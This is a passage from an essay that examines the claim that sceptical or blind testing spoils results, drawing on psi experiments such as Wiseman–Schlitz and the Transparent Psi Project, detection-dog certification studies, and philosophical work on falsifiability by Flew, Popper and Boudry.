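*Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (Wiseman and Schlitz, 1997) describes the best direct test. Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist, had found that people could sense when an unseen person was staring at them. Richard Wiseman, a sceptical psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, had looked for the same effect and found nothing. In October 1995 they each ran the experiment in his laboratory, using the same equipment and procedure and participants from the same pool.

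Each experimenter greeted a participant, attached electrodes to two fingers and left. The experimenter picked up a sheet giving the order of the trials only after leaving, then went to a room about 20 metres away, where a television showed the participant's image. In half of the 32 trials, each lasting 30 seconds, the experimenter stared at the screen, and in the other half looked away. The participant, who could not see the experimenter, filled in a questionnaire about psi and read dull magazines while a computer recorded the electrical activity of the skin, which changes with arousal. A colleague who ran none of the sessions had prepared the sheets, balancing the order so that a slow drift in the readings would not look like an effect.

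Thirty-two people took part, 16 with each experimenter. Schlitz's participants showed more skin activity when she was staring, with a p-value of .04, which means luck alone would produce a difference that large about once in 25 such experiments. Wiseman's participants showed no sign of an effect (p = .64).

The objection predicts a difference between experimenters, but when Wiseman and Schlitz compared the two groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = .17). The separate results look like what the objection predicts, but one result can pass the usual .05 threshold and another miss it even when the two differ little. The experimenters also did not assign people strictly at random. Whoever was free usually took the next participant, and on a few occasions, such as when someone was a friend or colleague, they decided beforehand who would run the session.

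Their discussion considered several possible explanations but, oddly, not luck. They thought that a flaw in the method was unlikely, since it should have affected both sets of results, and that participants would have found it very hard to cheat. Fraud by an experimenter was possible, though they had seen no sign of it. They suggested that Schlitz might have been better at bringing out her participants' psi. Her participants expressed somewhat more belief in it, but that difference narrowly missed significance too, and people's belief did not predict how they responded to the stare. They also suggested that both experimenters might have used their own psi to get the results they wanted.

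Skeptical Inquirer objected in 2000 that an experimenter who somehow controls the outcome would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect. This is right, and it also applies to the gentler explanation that Schlitz's charm helped her participants. Her charm could only help people sense a stare from 20 metres away if people can do that in the first place. Once ordinary explanations were ruled out, showing that the experimenter mattered would therefore have been evidence for psi rather than an alternative to it.

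In a second joint study in 1999, again only Schlitz got a significant result. But according to Psi Encyclopedia, which cites a message from Schlitz, it is unclear whether her participants were more aroused when she stared, as before, or less. If they were less aroused, the second study contradicts the first. In 2005, *Tacit Knowledge in Remote Staring Research*, which contains interviews with both researchers, still presented them as repeating their old pattern of results.

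The third study, published the following year, was meant to show which part of Schlitz's role mattered. This time, Schlitz or Wiseman could greet a participant whom the other would stare at. No combination of greeter and starer produced an effect. Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues gave two possible explanations in *Of two minds* (2006). Either the earlier results had shown real psi and something about the new study had disrupted it, or the earlier results were due to chance or a subtle flaw and there was no effect to find.

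Psi Encyclopedia prefers a version of the disruption reading, in which Wiseman's negative psi cancelled out Schlitz's positive psi because he was now involved in her sessions. It acknowledges that this explanation requires some assumptions. The explanation also doesn't seem to fit the study's design, which crossed two greeters with two starers. In some sessions Schlitz both greeted and stared, as she had in the earlier studies, and those sessions showed no effect either. Believers could reply that Wiseman was still involved in the study as a whole, but he was also involved in the first two.

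These studies deserve credit because a believer and a sceptic took the objection seriously and tested it together. Each study was too small to be decisive. Still, the believer's prediction did only moderately well in the first, had unclear results in the second and failed in the third, which is a fairly common pattern when there is no real effect.

### The Transparent Psi Project

A much larger collaboration took up the work of Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University who published nine experiments on precognition in 2011. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the curtain only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, participants picked the right curtain in 53.1% of 1,560 trials, while chance would give 50%.

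Sceptics blamed loose methods and the habit of publishing only successes, while believers pointed to other studies that had found the effect. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to design a replication that neither side could dismiss afterwards. They recruited a panel of 15 researchers who accepted the psi interpretation and 14 who rejected it, and revised the plan until both groups approved. Bem was on the panel. The project's supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023), shows that the believers gave the final design slightly higher marks than the sceptics did.

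The team designed much of the experiment around objections that believers might raise. A human experimenter briefed participants, though a computer would have been simpler, because some panel members thought human contact might help bring out the effect. The team kept the number of guesses at 36 per person, half of them for erotic pictures, partly because some parapsychologists think psi weakens with repeated use. Participants saw each result immediately, as in Bem's experiment. The team noted that this also addressed some parapsychologists' worry that whoever sees the results first can influence the data, since participants always saw them before any researcher did. The software sent the data straight to a public website as they came in, to make tampering and selective reporting difficult.

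Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. By the team's calculation, that result was 72 times more likely if people were guessing at random than if they could do better than chance. The study was large enough to have a more than 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%. It would probably have missed a rate of 50.2%, but an effect that small would do little to support the 53% Bem reported.

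Kekecs and colleagues also tested whether some people reliably hit while others reliably miss. The average could still be 50%, but people who did well on the odd-numbered trials should also do well on the even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two was 0.026, too close to zero to mean anything. With only 18 erotic trials per person, the study could not rule out a few gifted individuals, but it gave no support to the idea that two large groups were cancelling each other out.

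A believer could also complain about who ran the sessions. All the experimenters and laboratory heads completed a scale of belief in the paranormal that ran from 0 to 36, and the heads' median score was 1.5. But Patrizio Tressoldi, who co-wrote the paper and has written in support of the sheep-goat theory, led the laboratory at Padua and scored 23, and the one experimenter there scored 22. That laboratory tested 291 people, more than any other except the one in Budapest. Across the whole project, the experimenters' belief had almost no relation to their participants' scores. One believing laboratory in ten is not a strong test of the experimenter effect, but it is much better than none.

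The two sides had agreed on the wording of the conclusion for each possible result before anyone collected data. If the experiment failed, they would say that it was unlikely to yield evidence of psi and that earlier successes probably came from biased methods. They would also say that psi might depend on "some unrecognized moderating variables", or be too rare or small to detect. The believers on the panel therefore accepted that a failure would count against Bem's experiment, but not that it would count against psi itself. Von Osten never agreed to that much, though a sceptic might have hoped for more.

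The most thorough response from within the field came from James E. Kennedy, who had served on the panel. Although he had helped to introduce the term "psi experimenter effect" in 1976, he audited the project as if it were a clinical trial rather than blaming the sceptics' minds. He found that the team had broken its own protocol in several ways. For example, it had not kept the promised public record of changes to the software, and the server had overwritten its log of who had access. *Correction to* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) accepts his points, and his view that the breaches were unlikely to have changed a null result, but adds that they could have cast doubt on a positive one. They matter less for a null result because the main purpose of these precautions was to stop someone from faking hits, and there were no extra hits to explain.

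Bem had discussed his findings on American national television. The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* complained that the replication got hardly any headlines.

Some believers have continued to test large samples. Delorme, Radin and Wahbeh (2026), in *Probing Top Performers in a Forced-Choice Clairvoyant Task*, analysed more than 25 million guesses from an online game. Runs that ended at one of the planned lengths scored at chance. Runs that players broke off after one to three guesses scored above chance, as would happen if people sometimes quit while they were ahead. No sceptic was present to put these players off, though a believer in rapport could object that no friendly experimenter was present either.

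### Psi that avoids proof

Some parapsychologists, including Kennedy and the German physicist Walter von Lucadou, have drawn a more drastic conclusion from results like these. They argue that psi is elusive by nature and fades or changes form when researchers try to repeat it or pin it down. Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, compares repeating a psi experiment to asking a comedian to get a laugh with the same joke twice. He suggests that if psi needs novelty, a second experiment on the same hypothesis will do worse than the first, even though the effect was real.

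False findings also fade. If a researcher gets a striking result by luck, the next attempt will usually be less striking, and better controls will remove whatever came from a flaw in the method. In April 2026 the University of Virginia School of Medicine's *Scientists Mine 70 Years of Research in Search of Answers About ESP* reported that much of the neuroscience on extrasensory perception suffered from inconsistent methods and a lack of reproducibility. People who think psi is elusive would expect this, as would people who think it doesn't exist. The comparison with a comedian suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A successful experimenter could publish the full plan for a new experiment in advance, including the prediction and the statistics, and the experiment ought to work the first time. But Rabeyron also allows for effects that turn up reversed or displaced, and with enough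 freedom of that kind, almost any set of numbers will contain a success.

Kennedy also found that, in several collections of psi experiments, the larger studies had less statistically significant results than the smaller ones. If each participant has some psi, more participants should make the evidence stronger. Psi Encyclopedia therefore suggests that the effect comes from a single source, such as the lead researcher. But the same pattern appears in ordinary science, without any psi, when researchers publish small studies only if they succeed.

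Rabeyron's deeper argument is that a successful demonstration of psi would undermine the assumption that made it convincing. Experiments rely on the researcher's hopes not directly changing the result, but if psi exists, they might. His example is the ganzfeld experiment, in which a relaxed person wearing a mask and listening to white noise tries to pick out which of four pictures or videos someone in another room has been looking at. On average, people choose correctly about 33% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance. This could be telepathy, or the receiver could be foreseeing the moment when the experimenter reveals the answer. Researchers could test this by never revealing the answer to half of the receivers. But if only the other half did well, the experimenter's own psi might have produced the difference. Using ten experimenters would not solve the problem, because the influence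 might come from whoever analyses the data.

This difficulty has no real parallel among facilitators or dog trainers. Everyone agrees that a screen or a closed door can keep a facilitator's knowledge from reaching the speller. Psi is supposed to pass through doors, and even backwards in time. If someone who reads the data next year can influence them today, no trial is ever blind. The supplement to the Transparent Psi Project concedes that the team saw no way to protect the study against experimenter psi. It calls such effects "unmeasurable by nature", because anyone who tried to measure them might influence that measurement too.

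Blaming failed experiments on the experimenter's mind protects psi, but it makes the successful experiments nearly worthless as evidence. If a sceptic's mind may have spoiled Bem's experiment the second time, a believer's mind may have produced the hits the first time, and nobody has learned whether Bem's students could see the future. Rabeyron accepts this and thinks it makes most findings about how psi works unreliable. He thinks researchers should stop trying to prove psi by ordinary methods. He would keep some of the classic experiments as demonstrations, a kind of ritual, and expects them to go on producing significant results if people run them with enough motivation and creativity. Most of his colleagues want to keep the ganzfeld results as evidence of telepathy, which is hard to do while blaming failures on the experimenter's mind.

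Psychical researchers can make the milder claim that psi needs a friendly and confident experimenter, which remains testable. Researchers could randomly assign a few thousand people to experimenters who believe in psi or doubt it, let a computer choose the targets and record the guesses, and have both sides agree beforehand that equal scores would count against the claim. The Transparent Psi Project had most of what this test requires, but only one of its laboratories was led by someone who scored high on belief in psi.

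## The case made by dog handlers

When a working dog does badly in a blind test, its handler often says the test was unfair to the dog. Handlers have an advantage over psychical researchers here, because nobody doubts that dogs can smell drugs and explosives, and police forces and armies rely on them to do it. The dispute is about how well a particular dog and handler can search, and how much of their success in training depends on people who know where the target is.

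Blind trials also resemble a dog handler's normal work more closely than a facilitator's. In a real search, nobody knows where the bomb is, or whether there is one, so *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* calls double-blind testing the only kind that truly reflects working conditions. A facilitator can say that hiding the answer makes a conversation artificial, but handlers use dogs because they don't know the answer.

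### What handlers object to

Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, interviewed explosives-dog handlers waiting their turn during trials of an American certification standard. Many of them described detection as teamwork. One said that a gun fires the same way whoever holds it, but a dog handed to another officer will work without giving everything, "because it requires that emotional connection". Another said that a dog senses its handler's frustration and becomes frustrated too.

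Handlers also had practical complaints. One test used a line of 24 cardboard boxes, which moved when dogs bumped them, and handlers lost track of which boxes their dogs had checked. Some worried that earlier dogs had left distracting traces. Handlers from well-funded government agencies were used to a few containers set far apart, sometimes in different rooms. Other handlers said their dogs had alerted to unfamiliar but harmless things, including a container that trainers use to release odours. They suspected their dogs had learned to expect a reward for anything unusual. Many wanted more rest breaks, and many thought their dogs did better on the second day, after getting used to the place.

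Most of these handlers had little experience with the standard. Sucher and colleagues also surveyed handlers across the United States. Of those who answered, 92% said they had to hold some certification, but only 14% had certified a dog under this standard.

Still, the handlers generally didn't regard a poor score as a failure, and several wanted harder tests. One said he needed to make his mistakes in tests and not on the job. The handlers were not much like Wilhelm von Osten, who forbade further experiments on his horse.

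### Strange handlers and tense ones

The claim about the bond has some experimental support. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018) trained each of nine dogs for three months to find tiger droppings. Each dog then searched lines of bricks with two women, its trainer and a woman who had read notes about the dogs but first met them on the first day of testing, when she practised with them for about half an hour. Neither woman knew which bricks held the droppings.

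The dogs found 85% of the targets on average with their trainer, but only 48% with the stranger. Three of the nine never found a target with the stranger. The dogs were also more distracted with her, and more of them lowered their tails.

The dogs' individual scores suggest that the order of testing mattered as well. All three dogs that found nothing for the stranger were among the four tested with her first. Of the five tested with their trainer first, three found every target for the stranger too. An unfamiliar handler may be hardest on a dog when the test is also unfamiliar, though with only nine dogs the pattern could easily be luck.

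This is better evidence for the importance of rapport than parapsychologists have produced, but it gives handlers no reason to avoid blind tests. The trainer didn't know where the targets were either, and her dogs still found most of them. A blind test can keep the dog's own handler and hide only the location of the target. Her dogs might have had some help from an observer, who walked about five metres behind and told the handler whether each alert was correct. But the dogs that worked with the stranger did poorly even with the same observer present.

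The claim about tense handlers has less support. Dog Law Reporter's *Bomb Dogs Work Faster When Handlers Are Distracted* (2014) describes an experiment by Salman Zubedat and colleagues with five dogs and their handlers in the Israeli Air Force. Before some searches, the handler's commander took him aside for three minutes, gave him alarming false news, such as that he faced a military investigation, and ordered him to tell nobody. In other searches, commanders and strangers watched the handler, pointed at him and pretended to write comments. The handlers never knew where the explosives were.

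Avital (2015), a member of the team, said in a talk that they had worried a stressed handler might mislead the dog into a false alert. But no dog gave a false alert or missed a target in any condition, and the dogs found the explosives fastest when their handlers had just received the bad news. Zubedat and colleagues suggested that a preoccupied handler controlled the leash less, which left the dog freer to search.

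Five dogs is a very small sample, and the explosives stayed in the same places from one test day to the next, which may have made the task easier. Because every dog found all the explosives, the experiment could not show whether stress causes errors in a harder search. But the only effect it found was the opposite of the handlers' complaint.

Dogs may well notice when people are tense. *The odour of an unfamiliar stressed or relaxed person* (2024) found signs that the smell of a stressed stranger affects how dogs learn. The dogs' learning improved significantly between the second and third sessions only when they smelled stress in the third. So a dog may sense that its handler is nervous without searching any worse.

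### A standard that nobody passed

The complaint about strange rooms and containers came from handlers whose dogs had just done badly. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 working teams in an office building, a university and a prison. They used ANSI/ASB Standard 092, which American forensic-science bodies published in December 2022 to give explosives dogs a common test. Nobody had yet checked whether dogs that did well on the test also did well in real searches.

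Over two days, the teams searched rooms, vehicles, parcels, luggage and the line of 24 boxes for six explosives. To pass, a team had to find at least 90% of the targets and give false alerts less than 10% of the time. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met both requirements. The best team found 88% of the targets with a false-alert rate of 6%, and seven others found more than 70%. Fifteen teams found less than 35%.

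The searches were single-blind, so double-blind conditions can't explain these failures. Two evaluators watched each search, knowing where every target was, and immediately told the handler whether an alert was correct. Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators might have unintentionally given handlers clues, in which case the true scores would be even lower.

The results from the two days give some support to the idea that dogs needed time to settle in.

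| Task | Found on day one | Found on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive 4, first site | 28% | 74% |
| Explosive 5, first site | 8% | 50% |
| Explosive 5, second site | 25% | 74% |
| Explosive 2, third site | 92% | 35% |
| Explosive 4 in taped parcels, first site | 5% | 67% |
| Explosive 4 in untaped parcels, second site | 70% | 100% |

If strangeness were the main problem, though, dogs at the third site should have improved too, and overall they either stayed the same or got worse. Practice with the explosives themselves may explain much of the improvement elsewhere. Four of the six are difficult or expensive to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when another organisation runs a certification. The number of teams also differed between the two days. At the first site, 20 teams searched the taped parcels on day one but only 12 on day two, and the weaker teams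 may have been the ones that dropped out.

The parcels are the clearest case of an unfamiliar task. At the first site, the researchers filled the boxes with packing material and office supplies and taped them shut. Only one team in 20 found Explosive 4 on the first day, and many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes. At the second site, where the researchers folded the flaps without tape and left out the packing, seven teams in ten found Explosive 4.

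The handlers were probably right about why their dogs failed, but that doesn't make the test unfair. Someone who hides a bomb in a parcel will usually seal it, so a dog that can find explosives only in loosely closed boxes lacks an ability it needs, even though it could probably learn to search sealed ones quickly. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* reports that dogs did better with sealed parcels after less than a day of training, though repeated practice at the test may also have helped.

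The complaint about distractors has a similar answer. The dogs gave the most false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers use the pens to label containers and the bags to store explosives, so some dogs had probably learned to associate those smells with a reward. A handler told Sucher and colleagues that, without gloves, even the trainer can become "part of the dog's scent picture".

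Medical dogs can pick up the same kind of shortcut. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes a team whose dogs suddenly got much worse at recognising urine samples. The researchers looked for a cause instead of blaming the dogs' mood. They found that the dogs had been getting help in training from whether someone had put a test strip in the urine, a difference in preparation that the researchers could remove.

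Handlers might still say that a certification test has little to do with real work. Karpinsky and colleagues checked this by adding more realistic searches, including searches of people carrying bags, heaps of luggage and large outdoor areas. The eight teams that found more than 70% of targets in the certification searches found an average of 79% of targets in those searches and 86% in the realistic ones. Weak teams usually did badly in both. Only two teams did poorly in the certification searches but found most or all of the targets in the realistic ones (80% and 100%).

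This makes it unlikely that the boxes and other formalities greatly reduced the dogs' performance. It can't rule out nerves, since the realistic searches were also tests, held on the same two days in front of evaluators. Karpinsky and colleagues list anxiety, tiredness and heat among the possible causes of the low scores, but they didn't measure the dogs' or handlers' states. Records of real finds would be more convincing, but explosives teams have very few. One handler described searching about 500 cars, none of which contained explosives.

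### The red paper in the church

A much simpler experiment had made handlers far angrier. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, had 18 certified drug or explosives teams search four rooms in a church, twice each. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of the rooms (UC Davis Health, 2011). They had hidden no drugs or explosives, but had hidden sausages and tennis balls in two rooms to tempt the dogs. In one of those rooms, they put them at the red paper.

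The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. The total was about the same in each condition, but the red paper affected where the alerts happened. Handlers reported more of them at the paper than at the sausages and balls, so the handlers' beliefs seem to have mattered more than the dogs' interests. Searches with no alert, the only correct result, were more common in the rooms without red paper.

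Nobody filmed the searches, and the observers recorded only the alerts that handlers called. So Lit and colleagues could not tell whether handlers had cued their dogs or had mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert. Either would be a serious fault in a police team.

The handlers said Lit had tricked them. Lit, a former detection dog handler, told NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* that the study was "a real career-ender" because she couldn't get handlers to cooperate with more research. The handlers' complaint has some merit. A handler has good reason to believe a researcher who says where the target is, and calling an alert when the dog pauses there isn't foolish. Handlers seldom get such definite information on the job. People who volunteered to show what their dogs could do also had some right to resent appearing in the news as a cautionary tale.

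Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, raise the more technical objection that some smell might have stayed behind in the rooms. To keep up the pretence, an experimenter had carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into every room and briefly set them down by the door, which left no unexposed room for comparison. But the dogs did not alert around the doors, and smell left there would not explain why alerts clustered at the red paper. Smell might explain the cluster if the person who put up the paper had it on her hands.

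Another weakness is that the handlers had reason to expect a target in every room. The test included no room that they believed was empty, so no one can say how many of the 225 alerts came from that expectation. The comparison of alerts between places within a room is therefore stronger evidence than the total.

The situation was also somewhat more realistic than handlers claimed. Ensminger and Papet compare it to a case in which police have watched someone drive off with a pound of marijuana, and think it less relevant to a car that an officer stops on a hunch. But Gunnar Fulmer, a police handler, told NPR that officers mainly use the dogs to confirm what they already suspect, and that they get an alert about 99% of the time. An officer that confident may expect an alert without any red paper to suggest one.

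K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is Your K9 Nose Work Dog Working You* (2014) mentions a 2012 study in which dogs found real targets regardless of what their handlers believed, with no statistically significant rise in false alerts. That doesn't conflict much with the church experiment, because a dog can be good at finding drugs and still give false alerts when its handler expects drugs to be there. Lit and colleagues used no targets, so they could not have shown that the dogs were unable to find them, and Lit said at the time that the teams could still perform well.

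A blind test doesn't have to deceive anyone. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed one for a dog association in the Pacific Northwest in which handlers don't know the answer. He rolls dice to decide which suitcases or cars will contain drugs, so sometimes several searches in a row are empty. He told NPR that some new teams had failed such a run because the handlers couldn't believe there was nothing there. They kept taking the dog round the car, and may have seen an alert that wasn't one.

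### When the assessor does not know either

In a single-blind search, the assessor can still reveal the target's location, perhaps by going quiet or shifting position as the dog approaches it. Either the dog or the handler might notice. DeChant and colleagues tested for this effect by having 14 professional and 39 sport teams do one search while a judge watched and another while the judge faced a wall. Accuracy was statistically similar in both.

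That result is reassuring about this judge but is weak evidence about handlers, who didn't know the target's location in either search. The judge always knew it. She was also a researcher familiar with unintentional cues and presumably took care not to give any. The samples were small too. Among 14 professional teams, a drop of 20 percentage points would mean about three more failures, which could easily happen by chance.

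A larger set of results did show a drop. In *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, published in January 2026, Quigley-McBride, Prada-Tiedemann and Helfers analysed six years of drug-detection certifications, covering 133 teams and 667 first attempts. In single-blind trials, 94% passed the vehicle search and 100% passed the luggage search. When the evaluators didn't know the number or location of the targets either, 72% passed the vehicle search and 88% passed the luggage search.

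Evaluators may have unintentionally helped teams in the single-blind trials. But handlers could reasonably say that the double-blind trials were also harder because nobody could tell them whether to reward the dog, and perhaps because they had less idea when to stop. Many teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on a second attempt. That suggests inexperience was part of the problem, although some borderline teams would have passed by luck. To separate these explanations, testers could make every trial double-blind and vary only how much practice the teams had.

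Most teams passed when nobody present knew the answer. If the dogs had depended on cues from people, as Clever Hans did, nearly all of them should have failed. The handlers may therefore be right that double-blind conditions lower performance somewhat, but their claim is plausible only because double-blind tests have also shown that the dogs have a real ability.

Helfers has a stake in the subject. He has run double-blind certifications for about 15 years and also teaches them, according to HITS K9's *Conducting Double Blind Exercises for K9 Team Certifications and the ORT process*. Other testers share his view that the tests are fair. In Pest Management Professional's *Double blind difficult but worth it*, a trainer who has tested hundreds of police and pest-control teams responds to handlers who think such tests are too difficult. He writes that dogs that succeed in the field usually succeed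 in the test. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also found handlers generally positive, though they surveyed only 20.

Mantrailing, in which a dog is supposed to follow the scent of one particular person, has done less well in blind tests. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* reports on 70 teams that took part under their routine training conditions. In tests with a single trail, the dogs set off correctly 28% of the time and found the person 15% of the time. The routine conditions make an unfamiliar setting a less likely explanation. The dogs may have been unable to do the task, or the trails may have been unusually hard. Open trials on similar trails would help to show which.

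DeChant and colleagues also found evidence of ability that may not show up in a score. In another of their experiments, 20 professional teams searched a room containing one target, and half failed to find it. The researchers used video from two such rooms to compare how long the dogs that missed a target had sniffed at it and at a similar spot three metres away. Professional dogs had spent about nine and a half seconds longer at the target, and sport dogs about three seconds longer. Many of these dogs had probably smelled the target, but either they gave no clear alert or their handlers didn't recognise one.

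Defenders of a hidden ability should look for this kind of evidence. It shows the dog responding to the right place even though the team gave the wrong answer, and a dog that smelled nothing would have no reason to linger there. The person filming knew where the target was, so a repeat should use a fixed camera and keep her out of the room.

The study also supports the handlers' view that detection depends on both partners, but partly because the handlers' own judgement led to errors. This happened in an empty room too, where 40% of the professionals and 51% of the sport handlers called a false alert. Telling some handlers in advance how many targets there were did not change this. Eight sport handlers knew there were only two targets and had already found both, but two of them still called another.

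### Rewarding the dog at the right moment

The best argument against double-blind work is that it can interfere with how dogs learn. A trainer teaches a dog to sit at the smell of a drug by giving it a ball or food as soon as it sits. If the reward comes late, the dog may connect it with something else. And if nobody present knows whether a drug is there, the handler may reward a false alert, which teaches the dog to sit anywhere, or withhold a reward that the dog has earned.

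In *The Double Blind Training Trap*, Weiman (2026), a retired police dog trainer, argues that when neither the handler nor the trainer knows where the target is, they can't tell whether the dog was right, whether it missed something, or whether a miss was the fault of the dog, the handler or the surroundings. He calls this "shared ignorance", not training. The method he describes also hides the purpose of the exercise from the trainer, which NIST's definition of a double-blind assessment doesn't require. He doesn't object to double-blind testing, as long as people don't call it training.

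The reward problem is a much weaker excuse for a failed test. The dog finds out that no reward is coming only after it has chosen a place, so a missing reward can't explain a wrong choice on the first search of the day. A dog might lose interest after many unrewarded searches, or have learned from earlier double-blind sessions that alerts aren't rewarded. Testers can check for lost interest by seeing whether the dog's scores start high and then fall. They can also mix in searches where someone knows the answer, so that the dog keeps earning rewards.

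People who train dogs to detect disease especially need such methods because they may eventually want a dog to judge samples from patients who don't yet have a diagnosis. *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection* describes one arrangement. In single-blind sessions, an operator in the next building unit knew which sample was positive and signalled through a window whether the handler should reward the dog. In double-blind sessions, when the operator didn't know either, the handler always rewarded the dog. This keeps the dog willing to work but rewards mistakes, so it is better for a short test than for months of training. In the single-blind sessions, a handler who looks through the window before the dog has chosen might see the answer in the operator's face.

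Police-dog evaluators can wait until a dog alerts and then check whether it is right. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* describes a double-blind certification in which evaluators inspected the place after each alert to see whether the planted sample was there. This takes longer than asking someone who already knows where the sample is, but it prevents anyone from influencing the search and still lets the handler reward a correct find.

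A faster solution is to put the person who knows the answer out of sight. The hidden person answers yes or no, over a radio for example, only after the handler has called an alert and said exactly where it is. The dog gets its ball within a few seconds, and neither the dog nor the handler has had help in choosing. DeChant and colleagues did something close to this in their searches with the judge facing the wall, since she told handlers immediately whether each alert was correct. Moving her into another room would have removed the risk that her voice or posture gave something away. The team could also be required to commit to one place before she spoke, so that her answers couldn't help them.

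The same arrangement would work for much of training, where researchers and trainers still disagree. FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* reports that during training, handlers often knew where the explosives were and risked cueing the dogs unintentionally. Sucher and colleagues think teams who will have to work double-blind would probably benefit from training that way. Weiman is right that a trainer needs to see what went wrong and correct it promptly, and a hidden helper can't easily do that when a dog walks past a target without reacting. But after the handler declares the room clear, the helper can tell the team what it missed and let the dog go back for it.

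## Whether the objection can be refuted

A hidden helper with a radio addresses the dog trainers' complaint about late rewards. But critics doubt that any change to a test would satisfy some of the other people who make the objection. These objectors blame the presence of strangers when a subject fails, then find another explanation if the subject fails among friends. Critics argue that nobody can refute a claim defended this way, and that this is a reason to distrust it.

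### A claim that nothing could count against

The best-known version of the charge comes from an argument about religion. In *Theology & Falsification*, a short paper from 1950, the philosopher Antony Flew described two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One thinks a gardener must tend it. They keep watch but see nobody, so he suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nobody cries out and the dogs stay quiet. He then decides the gardener has no scent and can't feel electric shocks. The other explorer finally asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

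Flew reasoned that to say something is so is to deny that it isn't so. One way to find out what people are claiming is therefore to ask what they would accept as showing that they were wrong. If they would accept nothing, they haven't claimed anything. The believer began with a claim that the explorers could check, and gave up a little of it each time he explained away a result. Flew called this "the death by a thousand qualifications". He didn't object to every qualification, since a claim can be qualified a good deal and still be checkable, as when H. G. Wells's invisible man couldn't be seen but could have been smelled by a dog.

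The philosopher R. M. Hare, replying to Flew, suggested that religious statements don't assert facts but express a general attitude to the world, which he called a "blik". The presumption that a silent child understands may be a blik, but a court that has to decide who typed an accusation must establish the facts.

Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, was more interested in what separates science from its imitations. In Vienna in 1919, he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases in the same way and counted each as support. The theory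 could explain a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it and, equally well, a man who died trying to save the child, because it could say that each man was proving to himself that he dared to do it.

That same year, astronomers published photographs of stars taken during an eclipse. Einstein had predicted that the sun's gravity would make stars near it in the sky look slightly out of place, which nobody would have expected without his theory. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper decided that a success counts in a theory's favour only if the theory took a risk of this kind. He knew that people can always save a theory by adding an ad hoc assumption, one made only for that purpose, but he thought this lowered the theory's scientific standing. His remedy was to agree beforehand which results would refute the theory. The believers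 and sceptics who planned the Transparent Psi Project did this for Bem's experiment, though not for psi in general.

In his doctoral thesis, *Here be Dragons*, Maarten Boudry (2011) catalogued the ways people protect beliefs from evidence. In a chapter based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, he defines an immunizing strategy as an argument that people bring in from outside to make a belief more or less invulnerable. If the protection is part of the belief itself, as when parapsychologists hold that psi is elusive by nature, he calls it an epistemic defence mechanism.

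Several of the strategies resemble defences of failed tests. People can make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and then return to the bold one. An advocate would do this if she said a nonspeaking man had written a book, answered a failed test by saying all authorship is shared, and then credited the book to him alone. People can also reject the rules of testing, as some alternative therapists do when they say every patient is unique, so treated and untreated groups can't be compared. Or they can explain away criticism, as Freud did when he attributed hostility to psychoanalysis to his opponents' repressed wishes. Boudry also repeats the magician James Randi's story about a water diviner who left his failures out of his score, explaining, "When I fail, the powers aren't working at that time."

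Boudry doesn't think that believers have to plan any of this, which fits what Pfungst and Stumpf thought of von Osten. Critics can also wrongly blame a claim for its defenders' behaviour. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued, in discussing psychoanalysis, that a theory can be testable even if most of its supporters refuse to accept a result that counts against it. Likewise, von Osten's refusal of further experiments didn't make it impossible to test whether a horse could add.

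### When blaming the test is fair

Popper's rule is too simple if it means that a claim must be abandoned as soon as a prediction fails. The physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos similarly wrote that scientists propose "a maze of theories" and "Nature may shout INCONSISTENT". *Moving Too Fast*, a paper on ad hoc hypotheses, gives the example of using the moon's motion to test Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers need to know how far away the moon is, and they work out the distance by assuming, among other things, that light travels in straight lines. If the moon isn't where they predicted, one of these assumptions may be wrong instead of the law.

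The researcher in a message-passing test also assumes that the speller could see the picture, understood the task, wanted to answer and wasn't ill. A defender who says that one of these assumptions was false is doing what scientists often do, sometimes with great success.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was departing from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Worrall explains that this change also predicted the new planet's existence and, roughly, its mass and orbit. Astronomers looked for the planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Newton's theory needed replacing.

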